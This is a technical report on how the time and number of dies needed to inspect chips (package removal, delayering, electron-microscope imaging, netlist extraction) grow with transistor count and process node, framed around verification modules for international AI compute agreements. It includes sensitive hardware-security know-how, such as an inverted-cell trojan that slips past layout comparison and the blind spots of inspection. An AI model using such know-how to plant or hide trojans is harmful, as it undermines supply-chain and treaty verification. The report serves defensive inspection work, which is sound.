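# How the effort of inspecting a chip depends on its transistor count and process node

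## What it means to inspect a chip, and who would need to

Inspecting a chip means physically examining it to establish which circuitry it contains. Inspectors remove the chip's packaging, expose its layers, photograph them with an electron microscope, and either check the images against a design or rebuild the circuit from them. Firms use these methods to trace faults and to find counterfeits and copied designs. Inspectors also use them to look for hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuit made during its design or manufacture. The work takes skilled people and equipment worth millions of dollars. For that reason, as Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, it is used in practice mostly for national security and supply-chain checks.

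International agreements on AI could give states a new reason to inspect chips. Suppose two states, A and B, agree to limit the computing power they use to train AI models, and each allows verification modules in its data centres. These are small chips or devices that measure or report on AI hardware so that the other state can check compliance. B may fear that modules A built for B's data centres transmit B's secrets. If B built them instead, A may fear that they undercount B's use of computing power. In either case, the state that didn't build the modules would want to know what they contain.

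Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that states may have to develop new hardware for this purpose, and may have to design and build it together to keep hidden circumventions out. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a proposed "guarantee processor" that sits beside an AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitors all the instructions and data that pass in and out. He says it still needs research and development. The design is interesting for inspection because the module is separate from the AI chip and, if it only monitors and reports, could need far fewer transistors than the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100 AI chip. It would still have to keep up with the traffic it monitors, and Ansari notes that the published literature has not yet addressed how much this would reduce performance.

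### The parts of a chip

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. Current flows between two contacts, the source and the drain, and the voltage on the gate, which sits between them, turns that current on or off. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate (an unrelated use of the word), which computes a simple function of its inputs. A two-input NAND gate, for example, uses four transistors and outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1.

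Rather than drawing each logic gate, designers usually work from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made layout blocks that each perform one logic function. A library holds hundreds of cell types, and a design may repeat them hundreds of thousands of times. Filler cells, which have no logic function, close any gaps between the cells.

The transistors lie at the bottom of the chip, on the silicon. Above them are metal layers, which are flat patterns of wires embedded in insulating material. Short vertical connections called vias link one layer to the next. The 130 nm process of the American manufacturer SkyWater has five metal layers and a further layer for short local connections, according to the *Overview of Skywater Technology 130nm Process*. The most advanced chips have more than a dozen metal layers. The silicon and its layers together form the die, and a plastic, metal or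 ceramic package protects the die and connects it to a circuit board.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and its name is a length, such as 130 nm or 28 nm. Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that until the mid-1990s this length roughly matched both the length of the transistor's gate and the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Each generation made both about 30 percent smaller, which halved the area of a circuit, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5. Then manufacturers began to shrink gates faster than wires, and the names stopped matching either dimension. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Intel's 22 nm node of 2011 had 26 nm gates, a half-pitch of 40 nm, and 8 nm wide "fins", the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current.

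*ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, gives figures for the current "2 nm" node: gates repeat every 45 nm and metal wires every 20 nm. These distances matter to an inspector because the microscope has to resolve the physical wires and vias. Between Intel's 22 nm node and the 2 nm node, the number in the name shrinks elevenfold, but the distance between wires shrinks only fourfold, from 80 nm to 20 nm. Node names therefore rank processes correctly but don't show how much harder one is to photograph than another. "Mature node" is also a loose term; here it means 90 nm and above unless a source defines it differently.

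### From source code to silicon

Engineers first write a chip's logic as source code, in a language that describes how data moves between storage elements and changes along the way. In an example from Flashbots, one line of this code sets an output F to the inverse of "(A and B) or (C and D)". Software translates the code into a gate-level netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The example line might become two AND gates that feed a NOR gate, or one standard cell that performs the whole function. More software then places each cell on the die and draws the wires. The resulting layout file, usually in the GDSII format, contains the geometric drawing of every layer.

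To produce that file, designers need the factory's process design kit, which includes the standard cells. The factory turns the drawing into masks, which act as stencils for printing the chip layer by layer. The chip is then packaged, tested and loaded with secret keys. By Flashbots' count, as many as ten parties may handle a chip between the factory and the buyer.

An adversary can insert a trojan circuit at only some of these steps. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, names three: design, manufacturing, and an integration stage between them, when the designers join their own work to blocks bought from other firms. The paper scores the threat from groups of colluding adversaries from 0 to 10. A designer, integrator and manufacturer working together score 10. A designer and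 integrator score 8, and an integrator and manufacturer score 6, so a malicious designer ranks as a greater danger than a malicious manufacturer. The scores give only the order of the threats, not the size of the differences between them. The paper reasons that a designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs in testing, whereas a manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, where it is easier to find.

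That last step favors the defender too much. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) edited finished layouts of a small processor, replacing three standard cells in a 65 nm version and two in a 28 nm version with cells that compute the inverse function. They added no cells and moved no wires, yet the altered logic treats every program as if it had the highest privileges. They did not manufacture the altered chips. A single factory employee with access to the layout files could make such a swap, and so could an outsider who intercepted them on their way to the factory.

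Two states that distrust each other can inspect a chip's design more easily than its production, because both can read the source code and run the software that turns it into a layout. Harack and colleagues doubt that leading chipmakers or their governments would let foreign inspectors observe production, because this would reveal trade secrets that are too valuable to share. The remaining option is to examine the finished chip.

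### Checking a drawing and recovering a circuit

"Inspecting" a chip may mean either of two tasks, which differ in what they require and what they can reveal.

In a layout comparison, inspectors check whether the chip matches a layout file they already trust. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues removed silicon from the back of the die to expose the layer of cells. They photographed that layer and compared it with the layout file position by position, looking for logic cells where the file has filler and for cells whose type differs from the file's. They assumed that the factory or courier was malicious and that every earlier step was free of trojans. This kind of comparison checks the cells but not the wiring in the higher metal layers, unless the inspectors photograph those layers too.

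In netlist extraction, inspectors work out which circuit the chip contains without needing a drawing. They photograph all the layers, identify every cell, and trace the wires and vias between cells to produce a complete netlist. The netlist is hard to read. According to *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2017), a recovered netlist has no names or comments and doesn't mark where one functional block ends and another begins. An analyst who has every gate of a module may still not know what the module does. States that share the source code can take a shortcut by generating a netlist from it and comparing that with the extracted one.

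| Change to the chip | Layout comparison | Netlist extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Logic cell added in place of filler | Exposes it | Exposes it, given a netlist to compare with |
| Cell swapped for one with a visibly different pattern | Exposes it | Exposes it, given a netlist to compare with |
| Cell swapped for a look-alike with another function | Misses it | Misses it if the differences are too slight to see in any layer |
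| Altered doping (the impurities that set how silicon conducts) | Misses it in ordinary images | Misses it in ordinary images |
| Circuit slipped in before the layout file was final | Misses it, because the drawing contains it | Exposes it, given a netlist from the agreed source code |
| Weakness in the agreed source code | Misses it | Misses it, unless analysts work out what the circuit does |

Neither task detects doping changes, because they don't alter the shapes on the chip. Some electron-microscope methods make doping visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting good images of this kind across a whole die would be costly and difficult.

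Software can derive a netlist from the layout file, so a state that distrusts the file does not have to extract one from silicon. Inspectors can check on a computer that the layout follows from the agreed source code, then check under the microscope that the chip follows from the layout. Extraction from silicon becomes necessary mainly when someone withholds the layout file, which is usual in this industry. Factories keep their process design kits confidential, and Flashbots explains that the same secrecy agreements stop designers from publishing layout files. The exceptions are old processes. SkyWater's 130 nm was the most advanced node with an open kit when Flashbots wrote, so a mature node may offer the two states a layout file that both can hold, as well as larger features to photograph.

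Neither task shows that the agreed design is sound. If one state's engineers plant a subtle weakness in the source code and the other's overlook it, the factory will build the weakness into the chip, and the chip will still match its layout. Only a review of the design can catch this. Inspection also cannot detect whether someone in the supply chain kept a copy of the cryptographic key that a module uses to sign its reports, because copying a key leaves no mark on the silicon. If someone did keep a copy, the signed reports prove little.

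### Every design or every chip

Detailed inspection destroys the chip, so a state can inspect samples of every design but not the chips it installs. Harack and colleagues add that no known method can prove two chips identical, so finding no problems in dozens of samples does not guarantee that the rest of the batch has none.

How well random sampling works depends on how many modules a violator must alter to gain anything. If it is a large share, the sample will probably include at least one of them. If a single module is enough, for instance because it gives an outsider a way into a protected cluster of AI chips, sampling offers little protection. An inspector who destroys 50 modules out of 10,000 will miss the one altered module 199 times in 200.

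Some methods leave the chip intact. X-ray imaging can show a chip's structure in three dimensions, but at the necessary resolution it has so far required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. Infrared light passes through silicon and is cheap to use, but its images are too coarse to identify individual cells. They show roughly where the logic is, which could expose a large addition but not a swapped cell.

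Karadağ and colleagues divide a full destructive inspection into five stages. Inspectors first prepare the sample by opening the package and removing the die's layers one at a time. They photograph each exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which builds an image pixel by pixel with a beam of electrons. Because one image covers only a tiny part of a layer, software stitches thousands of them into a mosaic and stacks the mosaics so that the layers line up. Other software then marks the wires, vias and transistors or cells in the images. Finally, the inspectors extract the netlist from these marks. A mistake in preparation can permanently ruin a die, so extracting one complete netlist may take several samples. A layout comparison needs fewer of these steps, and Puschner and colleagues' version required images of only one layer.

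Each stage becomes harder as chips gain transistors and features shrink. Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify the most advanced chips after manufacture, but they limit this to chips above a certain complexity, since researchers can already reliably photograph simpler chips with much larger features. They leave the practical limit to future work, and expect that chips simple enough to inspect will be slower. Flashbots notes that larger features make a trojan easier to see, but also make it easier for someone who holds the chip to probe it for secrets. Researchers still dispute how far even inspected silicon deserves trust. Two states choosing how to build a verification module would need to know whether a larger node makes full inspection practical, and what they would give up in speed, power and tamper resistance.

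## Removing the layers

Before inspectors can photograph a layer with an electron microscope, technicians have to remove whatever covers it without damaging the layer. Older chips are easier to strip because they tend to have fewer layers, and their thinnest layers are thicker.

### Opening the package and cutting a cross-section

Most packages are plastic, and laboratories usually dissolve them in nitric or sulphuric acid, which leaves the die intact. Ceramic packages need mechanical or heat treatment. Where several dies share a metal lid, technicians mill the lid off. *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* (Torrance and James, 2009) says that package removal may be the only step that still follows traditional methods. This step depends on the package and hardly at all on the process node.

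Torrance and James, who worked at the Canadian reverse-engineering firm Chipworks, advise cutting through one die of an unfamiliar chip from top to bottom before stripping layers from any others. Under a microscope, the cut face shows the material and thickness of every layer. They examined a 65 nm phone processor from Texas Instruments with seven metal layers, each between 0.15 and 1.4 µm thick. The insulation between them was about 0.3 to 2.6 µm thick and consisted of six different materials, in films as thin as 47 nm.

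Technicians use these measurements to choose a recipe, a sequence of treatments that removes the layers one at a time. By 2009 a modern laboratory needed more than a hundred recipes for different processes and materials. Two states that build a verification module together could look up the materials and thicknesses in the factory's documents and develop one recipe for all their inspections. They would then use a cross-section to check those documents.

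### Stripping a layer and knowing when to stop

Laboratories have four main ways to remove material:

- **Wet etching** dissolves one material in a liquid and leaves others in place. It is cheap, but the liquid also eats sideways and can undercut nearby features.
- **Plasma etching** uses a reactive gas. It gives finer control than a liquid but needs more expensive equipment, which copper can contaminate.
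- **Polishing** grinds the die against a rotating pad with an abrasive. It works on many materials at once, but only if the die lies exactly parallel to the pad.
- **Ion milling** fires charged atoms at the surface to knock material off. Technicians often add a gas so that metal and insulation wear away at the same rate.

Most recipes combine several of these methods. Asadi's University of Florida lecture *IC Reverse Engineering* gives a sequence for a chip with aluminium wiring. Technicians polish the chip's protective coating flat, etch the insulation with plasma until the metal stands out, and photograph it. They then dissolve the aluminium, followed by the titanium, and polish the remaining insulation flat for the next layer. A final wet etch exposes the doped regions of the silicon.

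The hard part is stopping at the right depth. The colour of a thin insulating film changes with its thickness, so an optical microscope can show roughly how much is left. Some machines analyse the removed material instead. *Whole-Chip Delayering for Failure Analysis and Quality Assurance* (Douglass and Godin, 2023) describes a broad ion beam that strips a whole chip at once while a mass spectrometer identifies the atoms coming off. The copper signal rises at each metal layer and falls between them. To reach the fifth layer from the bottom of a chip with seven copper layers, an operator can set the machine to stop at the third rise. Douglass and Godin, who work for a company that makes such equipment, present the method as more repeatable than polishing or wet etching.

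### Why the surface must stay flat

An electron microscope photographs whatever is at the surface. If polishing removes slightly more from one side of the die, the image may show the third metal layer on the left and the second on the right. By the time the rest of the third layer appears on the left, its wires on the right are gone, and the extracted netlist will be missing the connections they made.

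On a die 10 mm wide, a tilt of 0.15 µm from edge to edge equals the full thickness of the thinnest metal layer in the Texas Instruments chip, so technicians have to hold the tilt well below that to keep the whole layer in view. Layers are thinner still at newer nodes. In *Homogenous Delayering*, a talk from a German laboratory that works on chips down to 7 nm, Kovač (2023) gives layer thicknesses of tens of nanometres and calls removing material evenly across several millimetres a key challenge.

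Layer thickness also varies within a chip, because the wiring becomes finer towards the transistors. In *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering*, Patel, Baur and colleagues (2021) stripped part of a 45 nm chip with 11 metal layers. The table shows some of those layers from top to bottom, with the share of each that technicians would lose by removing 50 nm too much.

| Layer | Smallest feature | Thickness | Share lost to a 50 nm error | Main method |
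|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal 11 (aluminium) | 4,000 nm | 2,225 nm | 2% | Polishing with a diamond film |
| Metal 9 and 10 (copper) | 800 nm | 1,200 nm | 4% | Polishing with fine silica |
| Metal 6 to 8 (copper) | 144 nm | 255 nm | 20% | Polishing with fine silica |
| Metal 1 to 4 (copper) | 70–100 nm | 136–175 nm | 29–37% | Polishing with a copper slurry |
| Lowest vias (copper) | 72 nm | 115 nm | 43% | Gas etching and ion milling from the back |
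| Transistor gates (silicon) | 40 nm | 65 nm | 77% | Gas etching and ion milling from the back |

An error that hardly matters at the top of the chip would destroy most of the gate layer.

### What changes with the node

Chips with features of 1 to 2 µm, which were typical in the 1990s, often had a single metal layer. According to Torrance and James, an analyst who removed the package could usually see every feature from above, without stripping any layers. By 2009, Torrance and James were extracting circuits from 45 nm chips with up to 12 metal layers.

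Chips made at the same node can have different numbers of layers. One 130 nm memory chip had seven metal layers, two more than SkyWater's 130 nm process. US engineers removed the layers of a small communication circuit on that chip, and Patel and colleagues later did the same with a 45 nm circuit of the same kind. The 130 nm circuit had 16 layers to photograph, counting vias, gates and silicon, and polishing and wet etching were enough to expose them all. The 45 nm circuit had 24, and those two methods failed on the lowest ones.

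Copper, the main wiring metal in the 45 nm chip, caused part of the trouble. It is soft, and on the lower layers it smeared during polishing and bridged separate wires, which looks like a connection in an image. The silica particles in the polish were 50 nm across, almost as large as the smallest wires, and could destroy or cover whole features. Patel's team switched to a slurry containing a chemical that slows the removal of copper. For the lowest layers, they used a beam of xenon ions on an area of only 0.05 mm², removing about 50 nm in each step of 10 to 15 minutes.

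Newer chips also use insulators that let signals travel faster than ordinary silicon dioxide does. Some of these are porous, so polishing wears them unevenly. On advanced chips, polishing also tends to round the corners of the die. *Novel Die Edge Delayering Methodology with Early Defined Lap Stop* (2025) describes a compromise in which technicians stop polishing while still in a sturdier insulating layer and finish with a xenon beam.

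### Working from the back

Technicians who start at the front of the die reach the thinnest layers last, after any unevenness has built up over many layers. If they instead turn the die over and remove the silicon underneath the transistors, they reach the transistors and the finest wiring first, while the surface is flattest.

The silicon is much thicker than the layers built on it, and the die is not flat. Principe, Asadizanjani and colleagues, in *Steps Toward Computational Guided Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits*, describe a packaged die with 775 µm of silicon that was bowed by 180 µm. The layers of the 45 nm chip have an estimated total thickness of about 13.5 µm, based on adding up Patel's measurements. A flat grinder would therefore cut through the circuit in some places before reaching it in others. The team used a machine that measures the die's shape as it grinds and follows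 the curve. It can leave 1 to 2 µm of silicon over the circuit across a die 25 mm wide.

Some information that is hard to get from the front is also visible from the back. Through the remaining silicon, the team could see which type of doping each region had, and so tell the two types of transistor apart. They did this over an area of 0.64 mm². Showing where the doped regions lie falls well short of detecting every malicious change in doping.

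### How long the automated process takes

*Large Area Automated Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits* (Principe, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes an instrument that automates the cycle of stripping and photographing a die. It contains a xenon beam and an electron microscope, so the die stays in place between steps. Each step takes about 7 minutes of milling and about 20 minutes of imaging. The process ran unattended for up to five days before someone stopped it. The instrument imaged a region of 800 × 800 µm to a depth of about 3 µm, in steps of 100 nm.

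A depth of 3 µm takes 30 such steps. At 27 minutes each, they take 13.5 hours, including 10 hours of imaging. This total may be too low for a region of that size. In the earlier paper, Principe and colleagues reported 20 minutes per set of images for a region of 400 × 400 µm, and 26 to 43 minutes for one of 800 × 800 µm, with 7 to 10 minutes of milling. The figures for the larger region give a total of 16.5 to 26.5 hours.

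Even at the lower total of 13.5 hours per region, one instrument would have to run for 88 days without a break to cover a die of 1 cm², which contains about 156 regions of this size. Technicians also can't simply move the beam to the next square. The beam and the gas act evenly only over a limited area, and neighbouring squares have to overlap to cover the whole die, so the beam would mill the overlaps twice. The simplest solution that Principe and colleagues offer is to mill at least two dies in a checkerboard pattern, so that each die supplies the squares missing from the other.

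In Patel's 45 nm chip, a depth of 3 µm would reach only from the transistors to about the eighth metal layer. The top three metal layers and their vias account for another 10 µm. Their features are large, so faster methods can handle them.

Smaller chips take far less time. Principe's team also worked on smart-card chips, which can have a sixteenth of the area of a 1 cm² die. Such a chip contains about ten 800 × 800 µm regions, which would take five and a half days at the same rate.

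### FinFET chips

Manufacturers moved to transistors with fins, known as FinFETs, from about the 22 nm node. Little of the published research on extracting circuits covers FinFETs or later designs. Karadağ and colleagues found 40 papers that state the node studied. Only four dealt with FinFET chips, and none with the gate-all-around transistors that came next.

Laboratories can still strip such chips. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes removing layers across an entire 10 nm FinFET chip. The team ground the silicon to less than 5 µm and located the doped regions with an electron microscope. They then used a gas to remove the remaining silicon down to the insulating trenches between the transistors. They removed the next layers with a beam of argon ions about 200 µm wide, adding water vapour so that different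 materials wore away more evenly. Each material gives off ultraviolet light of a particular wavelength when the ions hit it, so the team could detect when they had reached a new layer.

One drawback of the method is that the gas dissolves the fins and leaves only the trenches around them. Some areas of the chip also wore away more slowly than their surroundings, so remnants of one layer covered parts of the next. In the second metal layer, the wires were intact but differed in brightness, and the team considered them difficult or even impossible to trace with conventional software. They expect AI-based software to do better. A US intelligence research programme paid for much of this work, which suggests that government laboratories may be ahead of the academic literature.

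Engineers who look for manufacturing faults have worked at still smaller nodes. Kim, Tsao and colleagues (2021), in *A New Delayering Application Workflow in Advanced 5nm Technology Device*, used a xenon beam because the layers had become too thin to polish easily by hand. But an inspector looking for hidden circuitry needs to expose every part of every layer, whereas a fault analyst often needs to expose only one small part of a chip.

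### How many dies one netlist takes

In the method that Torrance and James describe, the laboratory prepares a separate die for each metal layer and one more for the transistor gates. With another for the cross-section, a chip with 12 metal layers takes 14 dies. A chip made on SkyWater's 130 nm process would take eight, if its local connection layer counts as a metal layer. The laboratory also needs spares to replace ruined dies.

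In another lecture, *Trojan Scanner*, Asadi says full reverse engineering takes 50 to 100 samples. The figure appears in a table comparing it with his own method, which needs one sample. He doesn't derive the figure or say which chip it applies to. For a chip with 12 metal layers, using 50 dies would mean ruining almost three for every usable one. A team that needed a separate usable die for each of the 24 layers in Patel's chip, and ruined half its dies, would also use about 50. That total is conceivable for an unfamiliar advanced chip, especially if it includes practice runs, but it looks too high for a mature chip with a tested recipe. On SkyWater's process, a laboratory that ruined half its dies would use about 15.

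Newer methods can need fewer dies than older ones. With the machine that Douglass and Godin describe, technicians can take a die out at one layer, photograph it, and put it back to strip more layers.

Using one die throughout also helps when the manufacturer is under suspicion, because every image comes from the same chip. If inspectors piece a netlist together from eight dies and only some of them contain a malicious change, they may photograph the affected layer on an unaltered die and miss the change. With a single die, however, one slip can destroy all the layers not yet photographed.

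## How imaging time grows with area, feature size and transistor count

An electron microscope records one pixel at a time, so photographing a layer takes roughly the number of pixels multiplied by the dwell time, the time the beam spends on each pixel. The number of pixels depends on the die's area and the pixel size, which is the width of chip surface that one pixel covers. Halving the pixel size quadruples the number of pixels.

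The many images that make up a layer have to overlap so that software can join them, and the beam scans the overlaps more than once. For a whole chip, the imaging time is

T = L × A × (1 + v) × t ÷ p²

where L is the number of layers, A is the area of the die, v is the extra area that the overlaps add (as a fraction of A), t is the dwell time and p is the pixel size.

A 5 mm² die made at the 130 nm node needs 8 billion pixels per layer if each pixel is 25 nm wide, which puts about five pixels across a 130 nm line. At 2 µs per pixel, imaging one layer takes 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours, excluding overlaps between images.

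The formula comes close to the time of a real scan. In *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis*, Courbon (2019) imaged one layer of a 45 nm chip measuring 9.3 × 10.4 mm, with 65 nm pixels and a dwell time of 1 µs. Without overlaps, the formula gives 6.3 hours. The images overlapped by 10 percent in each direction, which added about a quarter to the scanned area and raises the estimate to 7.9 hours. The scan took 8.5 hours. The difference is about half a second for each of the 4,500 images, probably the time the microscope took to move from one to the next.

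### The same area or the same circuit

How much longer a chip takes at a smaller node depends on whether its designers keep the area or the circuit the same.

At a fixed die area, imaging time is inversely proportional to the square of the feature size. Suppose a 5 mm² die moves from 130 nm to 28 nm and stays the same size. If its features shrink in proportion to the node names, they become 4.6 times narrower. To keep five pixels across each line, the pixel size has to fall from 25 nm to 5.4 nm. The die then has almost 22 times as many pixels, and one layer takes 4 days to image.

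If the designers instead keep the circuit and shrink everything in it by the same proportion, the die also becomes almost 22 times smaller, at 0.23 mm². It still needs 8 billion pixels per layer and takes 4.4 hours to image, because it has as many lines as before and each line gets as many pixels. The imaging time therefore depends on the number of transistors in the circuit, not on the node.

Circuits don't shrink exactly in proportion to the node name. CMP (2016), a French service that arranges small production runs, lists the number of logic gates per square millimetre for processes from the manufacturer STMicroelectronics. The table applies those densities to a circuit of 900,000 gates, which would fill 5 mm² at 130 nm. It assumes a dwell time of 2 µs, no overlaps, and pixels that shrink with the node name.

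| Node | Gates per mm² | Area of the 900,000-gate circuit | Time per layer, same circuit | Time per layer, full 5 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 35,000 | 25.7 mm² | 6.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 180 nm | 80,000 | 11.3 mm² | 5.2 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 130 nm | 180,000 | 5.0 mm² | 4.4 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 90 nm | 400,000 | 2.3 mm² | 4.2 hours | 9.3 hours |
| 65 nm | 800,000 | 1.1 mm² | 4.0 hours | 18 hours |
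| 28 nm | 3,000,000 | 0.3 mm² | 5.7 hours | 4.0 days |

Imaging the same circuit takes 4 to 6.2 hours at every node, whereas the time for a full die rises eightyfold. Down to 65 nm, density grew slightly faster than expected from the node names, so the circuit needed fewer pixels. Between 65 nm and 28 nm, density grew more slowly.

The choice of standard cells can affect imaging time more than the node does. At 130 nm, *Selection of standard cell library densities* lists one library with 110,000 gates per mm² and another, from the manufacturer UMC, with 260,000. Using the second instead of the first would cut a circuit's area, and therefore its imaging time, by 58 percent, which is more than any change of node in the table would. All these densities assume that cells fill the whole area, so a real circuit with gaps between cells would be larger.

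At the 130 nm density in the table, if each gate has four transistors, as a two-input NAND gate does, each transistor accounts for about 2,200 pixels per layer, or 4.4 milliseconds of scanning. A million transistors take 1.2 hours per layer, and a billion take 51 days. A circuit with 80 billion transistors, as many as NVIDIA's H100, would take about 11 years per layer with a single beam, and an ideal shrink to a newer node would not change that time.

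The University of Cambridge's *90 Nanometer Gate Length* describes a typical processor core as having 200,000 gates and four small memories, and occupying 1 mm² at 90 nm. Imaging each layer of a verification module built around a few such cores would take hours. Two states that want to keep imaging short would save more time by using a small circuit than by using an old process.

### How small the pixels need to be

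Inspectors can save a great deal of time by using pixels larger than the 25 nm ones in these examples. The table shows some of Asadi's scanning times for one layer of a 130 nm chip measuring 1.5 × 1.5 mm, with the pixel size calculated from the width of each image.

| Width of one image | Pixels per image | Pixel size | Dwell time | Time for the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 µm | 2,048 × 2,048 | 732 nm | 1 µs | 6 seconds |
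| 100 µm | 1,024 × 1,024 | 98 nm | 32 µs | 2 h 45 min |
| 100 µm | 2,048 × 2,048 | 49 nm | 32 µs | 10 h 45 min |
| 20 µm | 2,048 × 2,048 | 10 nm | 1 µs | 9 h 23 min |
| 20 µm | 2,048 × 2,048 | 10 nm | 32 µs | 11 days |
| 20 µm | 2,048 × 2,048 | 10 nm | 100 µs | 31 days |

Reducing the pixel size from 98 nm to 10 nm at the same dwell time lengthens the scan from 2 hours 45 minutes to 11 days, close to the hundredfold increase that the formula predicts. These scan times appear to be the time for a single image multiplied by the number of images that fit on the die. If so, they leave out overlaps and the movement between images.

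In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues used a version of this table to choose settings for finding altered cells. The fastest settings gave images too poor to reveal changes, and the slowest collected more detail than the task required. They therefore took slow, high-quality images of a trusted chip and compared them with quick, noisy images of each suspect chip. The slow scan is needed only once per design.

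Courbon could use 65 nm pixels on a 45 nm chip because he wanted only to recognise standard cells by the shapes of their sources and drains. He chose the pixel size to fit 29 pixels across the height of a cell. Five pixels across a 45 nm line would have required 8.7 nm pixels, and imaging would have taken 15 days instead of 6.3 hours. But his images didn't show the gates or wires, so he couldn't read each cell's function directly from them. A layout comparison can often use such coarse images, whereas netlist extraction needs images that resolve the narrowest wires and the gaps between them.

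The choice of pixel size also explains much of the difference between estimates for old and new nodes. *Applied Failure Analysis Tools and Techniques Toward Integrated Circuit Trust and Assurance* (Kimura, Waite and colleagues, 2021) estimates the time and storage needed to image 1 mm² of a single layer at 2 µs per pixel. The estimates are about 8 hours and 4.9 GB at 130 nm with 25 nm pixels, and a little over 29 days and 1.25 TB at 14 nm with 1 nm pixels.

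The 14 nm figures agree with the formula if overlaps add 25 percent to the area, but the 130 nm figures don't. The stated inputs for 130 nm give 0.9 hours, or 1.1 hours and 2 GB with the same overlaps, compared with the published 8 hours. The published time may include overhead that the article doesn't mention, or it may be based on smaller pixels. Pixels of 9.3 nm, which is 1 nm scaled up by the ratio of the two node names, would give almost exactly 8 hours. With the stated inputs, the 14 nm layer takes 625 times as long as the 130 nm layer, but the published times differ by a factor of only 87. Imaging time grows with the inverse square of the pixel size, which is much slower than the exponential growth that Kimura and colleagues describe.

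Even the factor of 625 depends on a demanding choice of pixel size at 14 nm. A 1 nm pixel puts 14 pixels across a 14 nm line, while the larger pixel used at 130 nm puts about five across a 130 nm line. With five pixels per line at both nodes, imaging the 14 nm layer would take 3.2 days without overlaps. Kimura and colleagues chose 1 nm because some features on advanced chips are less than 10 nm wide, as the fins of Intel's 22 nm transistors already were.

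An inspector tracing wires can use larger pixels than the node name implies. On STMicroelectronics' 65 nm process, metal wires repeat every 200 nm, according to *STMicroelectronics Wins the Race to Deliver First 65-nm CMOS Design Platform* (2004). On Intel's 22 nm process, they repeat every 80 nm. If pixel size scales with this spacing, imaging time per square millimetre rises about sixfold from the 65 nm process to the 22 nm process, compared with about ninefold if pixel size scales with the node name.

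### What an ideal shrink leaves out

For several reasons, a small, dense circuit takes longer to photograph than the same circuit made on an older process, even when the number of pixels per layer hardly changes.

Imaging time also grows with the number of layers. CMP lists six metal layers for STMicroelectronics' general-purpose 130 nm process and ten for its 28 nm process. With the vias, the gates and the silicon, that makes 14 layers to photograph at 130 nm and 22 at 28 nm. Based on the times in the first table, photographing all the layers of the 900,000-gate circuit would take 62 hours at 130 nm and 126 hours at 28 nm. This overstates the difference, because four of the ten metal layers at 28 nm are thicker than the rest, and inspectors could probably photograph those with larger pixels.

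The pads that connect a chip to the outside world don't shrink along with its transistors. CMP's list has pads of 30 to 80 µm. A module with 100 pads of 50 µm around its edge would need a die at least 1.25 mm wide, or about 1.6 mm² in area. At 28 nm, the 900,000-gate circuit would occupy less than a fifth of that area. Inspectors would still have to check the rest, because an adversary could have hidden circuitry there, and photographing the whole die with 5.4 nm pixels would take 30 hours per layer. Larger pixels could save time where the die is supposed to be empty. At 130 nm, the circuit is large enough for the pads to fit around its edge.

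*How should a fixed budget of dwell time be spent* (2018) explains that dwell time depends on how clean the image has to be. Electrons reach the detector at random, so halving the noise relative to the signal means keeping the beam on each pixel four times as long. Smaller pixels also need a narrower beam, which usually carries less current and so gives a weaker signal. A dwell time of 2 µs that gives clear images of a 130 nm chip may therefore be too short at 28 nm. But Vashistha and colleagues note that a longer dwell time also affects how much charge builds up on the surface, and this charge can distort the image.

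Kimura and colleagues assume 1 nm pixels for a 14 nm chip, a pixel size they put at the limit of the best electron microscopes. Smaller pixels would make the scan longer without showing more detail.

Zhang, van der Wal and colleagues explain in *Fast, Full Chip Image Stitching of Nanoscale Integrated Circuits* that operators keep the overlaps between images small to save time. If the stage drifts or stops slightly out of place, a small overlap may contain too few matching features for the software to join the images. An error of 50 nm is two pixels at 130 nm and nine at 28 nm, if pixel size shrinks in proportion to the node name. Large dies also need refocusing. Courbon measured the focus at three points near the edges of his die and let the microscope interpolate between them, but the microscope could not adjust the contrast separately for each chip when he loaded several at once.

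Operators also need time to find settings that work. Karadağ and colleagues report that the best settings differ between instruments, even for the same layer of the same chip. The best settings also depend on the layer. For metal, operators prefer a detector that picks up beam electrons scattered back by the chip, because it shows strong contrast between metal and insulation. For transistor gates, they use one that picks up electrons knocked out of the surface, which shows fine surface relief.

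These effects all favor larger features, but most of them are small compared with the effect of circuit size. The doubling from extra layers, for example, is no larger than the effect of doubling the number of transistors.

### When a light microscope is enough

A camera on a light microscope records every pixel at once, so it is far faster than a scanning beam. Torrance and James found light microscopes sufficient for chips down to the 0.25 µm (250 nm) generation. They report that at 0.18 µm, light microscopes can no longer resolve the smallest features, so the laboratory has to use an electron microscope.

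The threshold comes from diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through a lens. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) gives the smallest spot size as about 0.61λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Green light has a wavelength of about 0.55 µm, and a good lens used with oil has a numerical aperture of about 1.4, which gives a spot of 0.24 µm.

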